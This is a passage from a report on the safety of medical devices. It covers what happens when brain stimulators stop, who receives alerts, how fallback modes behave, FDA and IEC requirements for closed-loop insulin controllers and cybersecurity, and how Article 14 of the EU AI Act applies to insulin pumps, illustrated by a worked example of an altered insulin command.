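Removing a faulty implant is seldom the best option either. For recalled Sprint Fidelis leads that still worked normally, Medtronic judged preventive surgery riskier than leaving the leads in place, even though a fracture could cause serious injury. A less drastic option is to turn off an implant's wireless functions, as US Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly asked his doctors to do, according to *Security of implantable medical devices with wireless connections*. That might be reasonable for someone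 likely to be the target of an attack. For most patients, it would do more harm than good if it also cut off the remote monitoring that can alert a clinic to a failing lead.

The same paper warns that media reports of attacks could unfairly damage the reputation of implants that save lives. A security notice can also do harm if it frightens a patient into refusing treatment. In 2021, the FDA published advice on telling patients about security flaws. The agency recommends using plain language, putting the most important information first, being honest about what is still unknown, and giving clear steps that patients can take. Patients with implants should be told to keep using them unless a doctor advises otherwise.

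### When brain stimulation stops

The effects of losing brain stimulation appear more slowly than those of fibrillation but can appear faster than ketoacidosis. In Parkinson's disease, tremor may return within minutes of the stimulator stopping. Slowness and stiffness get worse over roughly the next hour, and posture and walking can keep worsening for several hours. Most people can wait safely for the clinic to restore stimulation, though they may be very uncomfortable and likely to fall.

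A few patients become dangerously ill when brain stimulation stops. Neurologists have described patients, often with advanced disease and years of stimulation, who became severely rigid and feverish after a battery ran out or surgeons removed an infected stimulator, and some died. Medication did not always make up for the missing stimulation, so doctors treat the condition as an emergency and try to restore stimulation quickly. The evidence that this danger is real comes from case reports, which cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

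If someone switches off a patient's brain stimulator by mistake, pressing a button on the controller may be enough to restart it. But once her tremor returns and her movements slow, she may be unable to reach or use the controller. A carer who knows how to check the stimulator could then help more than a louder alarm would.

An attack can also leave a brain stimulator running at the wrong strength. Straw and colleagues point out that a patient may have no way to disconnect an implanted stimulator, whereas she can take off many other devices. Even if she can switch it off with the controller, doing so may bring back the symptoms it was treating. Returning to settings that had worked for her would be safer, and the device could store these where a home controller cannot change them.

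In February 2025, the FDA approved an adaptive Medtronic system for Parkinson's disease that measures electrical activity in the brain and adjusts stimulation to match, within limits that the clinician sets. Its fallback is constant stimulation, much as an automated insulin system returns to programmed basal insulin. Patients in the system's main trial were already stable on constant stimulation when they joined, so for people like them the fallback is a treatment that has worked before.

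In a hypothetical example, a clinician allows stimulation to vary between 2 and 3 milliamps for a patient who did well on a constant 2.6. If the brain signal becomes unreliable, the stimulator can deliver a steady 2.6 milliamps. She may have some extra involuntary movements when that is too strong, or some stiffness when it is too weak, but she doesn't suddenly lose stimulation. If a false signal drives the adaptive program to its lower limit, she still gets 2 milliamps.

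This fallback is safer than the insulin fallback in one respect, because a clinician can reduce stimulation at once but cannot remove insulin already delivered. However, the old setting may no longer suit a patient whose disease has progressed, so clinics should review it regularly. Constant stimulation also needs a working generator, so when the battery is running down, only an early warning and a prompt replacement will help.

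### Who can act on the alert

For both implants, the right person to alert depends on what has gone wrong and how soon someone must act:

| Problem | Alert first | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|
| ICD lead shows signs of failure | Clinic and patient | Check the recordings and arrange care before a shock |
| Someone has left ICD shocks switched off | Clinic and patient | Confirm whether it was intended and restore them |
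| Fibrillation continues despite the ICD | People nearby and emergency services | Start chest compressions and use an external defibrillator |
| Unknown equipment contacts the implant | Patient, then clinic | Move away, then have the settings checked |
| Brain stimulator stops | Carer and patient, then clinic | Try to restart it and get urgent help if that fails |
| Adaptive stimulation becomes constant | Clinic, with a quiet notice to the patient | Find the cause and adjust the fallback if necessary |

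An ICD alert sent straight to the clinic doesn't depend on the patient hearing a tone, and it lets a doctor examine the evidence sooner. But the clinic may be closed, or the patient may be out of range of her home monitor. *Remarkably high and accelerating failure rate of a widely used implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, which studied a different family of failure-prone leads, supports combining remote monitoring with an alert that the patient can hear or feel. It suggests that a phone app may eventually replace the home monitor. An app would make the monitoring portable, but muted notifications and failed updates could interfere with it, as they already do with glucose alarms.

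Carers are more important for brain stimulators than for defibrillators, but as with insulin pumps, the carer who gets the alert may have caused the harm. The clinic should therefore get its own record whenever stimulation stops, through a connection that the controller cannot disable. If the stop is unexplained, staff should speak to the patient directly.

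## What regulators require of stopping, alerting and handover

Regulators leave most choices about stopping, alerting and handover to the device's maker, who has to show that those choices are safe. In the United States, makers must follow acts of Congress and FDA regulations, but FDA guidance is voluntary. International standards are mostly voluntary too, but the FDA recommends several by name, and a maker that uses another method should expect to show that it works equally well.

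### Fallback and handover

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is guidance for devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, such as insulin systems, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. Parts of it may also apply to pacemakers and brain stimulators, but long-term implants raise further questions that it does not cover.

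The FDA defines fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. Under this definition, a pump that continues basal insulin and a pump that stops completely are both in fallback mode. The definition comes from IEC 60601-1-10, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard that sets requirements for designing and testing physiologic closed-loop controllers, including those that use neural networks (IEC, 2007).

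In the FDA's example, a device whose sensor disconnects can keep delivering the drug at a preset level, rather than stop, while it notifies the user. It should show why it changed mode, how much of the drug it gave automatically, the recent vital signs and how to fix the problem. Before automatic treatment resumes, it should prompt the user to enter any treatment she gave manually. This prompt would fix the problem the MiniMed 670G had with insulin given by pen.

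Fallback should not get in the way of a user who wants to take over. Makers should consider how quickly the user can react, whether she can reach the necessary controls and what training she needs. The FDA suggests no standard reaction time. Judging by the unanswered night-time suspensions in the ASPIRE trial, a fallback that is safe only if the user responds within an hour would not protect some users while they sleep.

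If the instructions rely on the user to recognise a dangerous situation and intervene, FDA guidance recommends that the maker provide test results showing that this protection is adequate. A test in which a volunteer answers an alarm in an office at 2 p.m. does not show that a wearer will answer one at 3 a.m. The FDA recognises that simulated tests may miss errors caused by automation, so it also recommends that makers record during clinical studies how people respond when a device enters fallback.

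### Over-reliance and lost skills

The FDA names four ways automation can make users less able to intervene. An insulin pump user shows automation bias if she believes a sensor reading of 60 mg/dl without checking it, and complacency if she stops looking at the pump because it usually works. She loses situational awareness when she no longer knows how much insulin the algorithm has given. Skill degradation means she has forgotten how to work out a dose herself.

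The FDA suggests that trainees experience failures in practice sessions, including warnings that do not work and rare emergencies. An insulin pump user could practise managing without automation for an evening, using a meter and a pen. One session when she first gets the pump would probably not be enough.

Automation can also hide an illness by compensating for it. Suppose an infection doubles the wearer's insulin needs, and the algorithm raises her basal rate from 0.8 to 1.6 units an hour. Her glucose stays at 130 mg/dl, so no glucose alarm sounds. If the sensor then fails and the pump returns to its preset 0.8 units, she gets half the insulin she needs. To prevent such surprises, the FDA recommends that devices display current and past doses, with alarms where necessary. Devices should also warn the user when they approach their limits, for instance after delivering at the maximum rate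 for longer than expected.

### The American rule for insulin controllers

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets binding conditions, called "special controls", for software that calculates insulin doses and sends them to a separate pump. The FDA created this category in December 2019, when it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ. MobiHealthNews reported that the agency warned at the time that lost communication or an exploited security flaw could lead to low glucose or to high glucose, including ketoacidosis.

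Under the rule, makers must have measures to ensure that "safe therapy is maintained" when a connection fails and when it returns. Their tests must show that the system properly handles and records commands, malfunctions and blocked tubes while the connection is down. The rule does not define safe therapy or set a time limit, so makers have chosen different fallbacks. Innolitics, which republishes FDA clearance summaries, reports that the Omnipod 5 delivers no more than the wearer's preprogrammed basal insulin after 20 minutes without sensor data. This limits the risk of an overdose but leaves high glucose uncorrected.

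The same regulation covers software that can only suspend and resume insulin, according to the FDA's *Product Classification* database. In February 2026, the FDA cleared Medtronic's predictive low-glucose software under this regulation. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) states that the software has no user interface and that its alerts appear on the pump or in Medtronic's app. The software therefore triggers the suspension but relies on another product to alert the patient. For systems with several products, the FDA requires a plan for dividing complaints, injury reports and investigations among the manufacturers.

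The controller must also keep operating safely when it receives data outside specified limits. This requirement protects against a glucose reading of 5,000 mg/dl, but not against a falsified reading of 220 mg/dl, which is within any reasonable limit. The maker must address that danger under its wider duties to secure the connections and control hazards.

The controller must record each command, the pump's confirmation, alarms, acknowledgements and lost connections. These records could show whether anyone acknowledged an alarm before a severe low. The published account of the two severe lows in the Cambridge trials does not include this information.

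### What a device should do during an attack

The FDA issued *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) on 3 February, replacing a version from June 2025. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, the revisions partly align the guidance with new quality management rules. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) still described it as the latest version in June. The guidance is not binding, but a 2022 law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan for security flaws and provide reasonable assurance that the devices are secure.

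The FDA recommends that devices detect, record and act on attempts to compromise them. The maker should weigh the benefits against the risks before letting a security event change how the device normally works. A suspicious command alone is therefore not enough reason for an insulin pump to stop treatment, because the maker also has to consider how stopping would affect the patient.

Devices should notify users of malfunctions and unusual behaviour, including any that might come from a security breach. The FDA's examples of security events include login attempts, changed settings and unusual network traffic. Waking a pump's wearer for each of these would soon cause alarm fatigue. But the FDA notes that patients, manufacturers and service staff differ in what they can do about a threat, and recommends matching the action to the user. A pump could reasonably record a failed login for the manufacturer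 and wake the patient only when her insulin might be affected.

Essential functions should keep working even when an attacker has compromised part of the device. The maker should also specify how well each component can work alone if communication fails, including during a long outage. An insulin pump could meet these recommendations by storing a basal programme that the phone cannot change. The FDA separately recommends a way for an authorised user to restore trusted settings. A sleeping patient cannot log in, so the fallback has to start automatically.

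The FDA recommends requiring an extra physical action, such as pressing a switch, for potentially harmful commands where authentication alone may not be enough. Requiring a button press on the pump before any large bolus would stop a remote attacker, but not an abusive partner who is holding the pump. The FDA also recommends limiting what each user can do, so that someone with a patient's login cannot change drug doses reserved for a clinician. This limit protects insulin users less because they have to give their own boluses.

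### How urgent an alarm is and who can change it

In its closed-loop guidance, the FDA explains that an alert intended to control a risk counts as an alarm condition under IEC 60601-1-8, the international alarm standard. This includes a security alert meant to limit harm from an attack. The maker should evaluate such alerts as part of the alarm system, and cannot avoid the rules for alarms by calling them notifications.

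According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, the standard separates physiological alarm conditions, which come from measurements of the patient, from technical ones, which come from the equipment. In an attack, a low-glucose warning would be physiological and a warning of an altered command would be technical. This distinction matches the one between alerts about effects and alerts about causes.

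The maker gives each condition high, medium or low priority according to how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. Guidance reproduced in Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2* reserves high priority for the few conditions that need an almost immediate response, and advises choosing the lowest priority the risk analysis allows. One of its examples of delayed harm is the failure of a maintenance fluid pump, which would injure the patient only after many minutes or hours. A stopped insulin pump is similar because ketoacidosis takes hours to develop, but a large insulin overdose probably deserves high priority.

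These priorities describe how quickly someone must act, not how loud an alarm must be to wake a sleeping wearer. A wearer could sleep through a quiet medium-priority alarm for so long that delayed harm becomes urgent. An alarm that escalates would fit the danger better. Har-El's *A.1 General guidance* recognises that an alarm system can itself be hazardous if it fails to warn, prompts the wrong response or makes people less vigilant.

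A 2020 amendment to the standard addresses alarms sent between devices. According to the IEC (2020) summary, it distinguishes systems that guarantee delivery of an alarm from systems that only provide information. Ordinary phone notifications seem closer to the second kind, so a maker that relies on a phone to control a serious risk needs another way to ensure the alarm arrives.

The standard also defines consistent control states and markings for alarms, according to the IEC (2006) catalogue. Pausing a sound for a limited time is different from switching it off indefinitely. The operator can often do either, but the responsible organisation can restrict changes to the default settings. In a hospital, the operator is usually a nurse and the responsible organisation is the hospital, so the restriction can stop a tired nurse from changing the ward's defaults. At home, the patient may fill both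 roles, in which case the restriction does little to stop them from changing the defaults when they are tired.

### Halting in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice problems, resist over-reliance and override its output. They must also be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it halt "in a safe state". The Act requires these abilities only as "appropriate and proportionate", and it does not define a safe state.

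For an insulin pump, the meaning of stopping depends on what has to halt. If the AI system is the dosing algorithm, it can halt while the pump continues to give preset basal insulin. This seems the better reading, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act aims to reduce risks to health, and cutting off insulin when glucose is 280 mg/dl would add to them. Article 15 also supports this reading, since it allows makers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans.

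Preset basal insulin is not always safe either, for example when glucose is low and falling. A stop button that always leads to the same treatment will therefore be wrong for some patients. The maker could offer one control that ends automatic dosing and chooses the fallback treatment based on the patient's glucose, and another that stops all delivery during an overdose. If an attacker controls the pump, neither control can be trusted, and the patient has to take the pump off and inject insulin.

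Fallback treatment could satisfy Article 14 if the maker shows that it is safe in the situations likely to trigger it. An adaptive brain stimulator could likewise halt its algorithm and continue with constant stimulation. Article 14 requires both a halt and safety, and the maker of a life-sustaining device would have to choose between them if, as a lawyer could argue, a device that is still delivering treatment has not halted.

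It is less clear who would oversee an insulin pump at home. Article 14 refers to people assigned by a "deployer", a term the Act defines to exclude anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A patient wearing her own pump therefore seems not to be a deployer, and her clinic does not watch the pump overnight. However, the Act also allows makers to build oversight measures into the system, which gives them a way to protect a patient who cannot oversee it continuously.

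These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. It postponed the date for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The law firm CMS attributes the delays in the Act's timetable to late standards and guidance and to national authorities being set up slowly. The Omnibus also clarified the scope of the grace period for some systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

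The law may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal to make medical device law the primary framework for these products. Some insulin pumps may fall outside the AI Act anyway, because a pump that follows only a simple rule written by its designers, such as stopping insulin at a glucose level of 70 mg/dl, probably does not meet the Act's definition of AI.

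### An altered command at 280 mg/dl

Suppose person B from the earlier example is asleep at 3 a.m. Her glucose is 280 mg/dl, she has 0.2 units of insulin on board, and she needs about 4 more units to reach her target. The algorithm orders a correction of 1 unit, but the pump receives an order for 10 units. A security check finds the difference before the pump delivers any insulin.

| Text | Requires or recommends | Leaves to the maker |
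|---|---|---|
| FDA closed-loop guidance | A tested fallback and information that helps her take over | Whether the fallback gives basal insulin or none |
| FDA insulin controller rule | Secure commands, control of hazards and a record of events | How to treat her after the pump rejects the command |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Detection, notification and a weighing of benefit and risk before treatment changes | Whether the risk justifies a stop |
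| IEC 60601-1-8 | An alarm priority based on the possible harm and its timing | The risk analysis behind that priority |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | A sound process for developing and testing the controller | The treatment that suits her |
| AI Act, Article 14, from August 2028 | A way for a person to intervene or halt the system safely | What a safe halt means for an insulin pump |

Rejecting the 10-unit order is easy to justify under all of them. Deciding what the pump should do next is harder, because the phone may no longer be trustworthy. Preset basal insulin would leave her glucose high, and a two-hour stop would eventually raise it further, as in the earlier example.

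None of the texts specifies the right choice. The American rule on lost communication does not directly cover an altered command, but it would apply if the pump responded by cutting off the phone, and the maker would then have to ensure that safe therapy continued. A two-hour stop might meet this requirement, because the experiment found such stops safe even when glucose started high. A stop that lasted until the patient woke up would be much harder to defend.

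The pump's best response would be to reject the command, disconnect the phone, continue preset basal insulin and sound an alarm. The alarm should report whether the patient received any of the altered dose. If the pump had delivered 3 units before it detected the attack, she would need about 1 more. If she did not know this and injected 4, she would have 7.2 units on board, enough to lower her glucose by 288 mg/dl and cause a severe low. She should also do a finger-prick test before injecting anything, since an attacker who can alter commands may be able to alter readings.

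If the pump can confirm that it delivered none of the altered dose and that basal insulin is running, it seems reasonable to wake her with a medium-priority alarm that escalates. If it cannot rule out that she received all 10 units, her glucose may fall by 400 mg/dl, and the pump should use its most urgent alarm.

If the patient's glucose were 95 mg/dl and falling, the same texts would allow the pump to stop insulin immediately. The FDA notes that safe protections differ between patient populations and settings, but it does not tell makers how to adapt a response to a patient's current glucose.

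### Security alerts that patients set themselves

Article 14, the FDA's closed-loop guidance, its insulin controller rule and its recommendations on detecting attacks and notifying users contain nothing specific about patients setting their own security alerts. Some of their more general provisions are still relevant.

In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA suggests that instructions identify any settings that could increase security risk if changed, and it gives changed settings as an example of a security event. If a weaker alert would leave patients less able to respond to an attack, the maker has good reason to warn them about that setting and record any changes to it.

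The closed-loop guidance recommends that makers describe the range of each setting that users can change. Their tests can include an analysis showing that the device meets its specifications across all combinations. An alert with nine possible thresholds, from 60 to 100 mg/dl in steps of 5, and four options for repeating would have 36 combinations. A maker could easily test these on simulated patients but not on people asleep at home. This is another reason to keep a fixed alarm beneath the personal ones, since the maker could test that one thoroughly with sleeping users.
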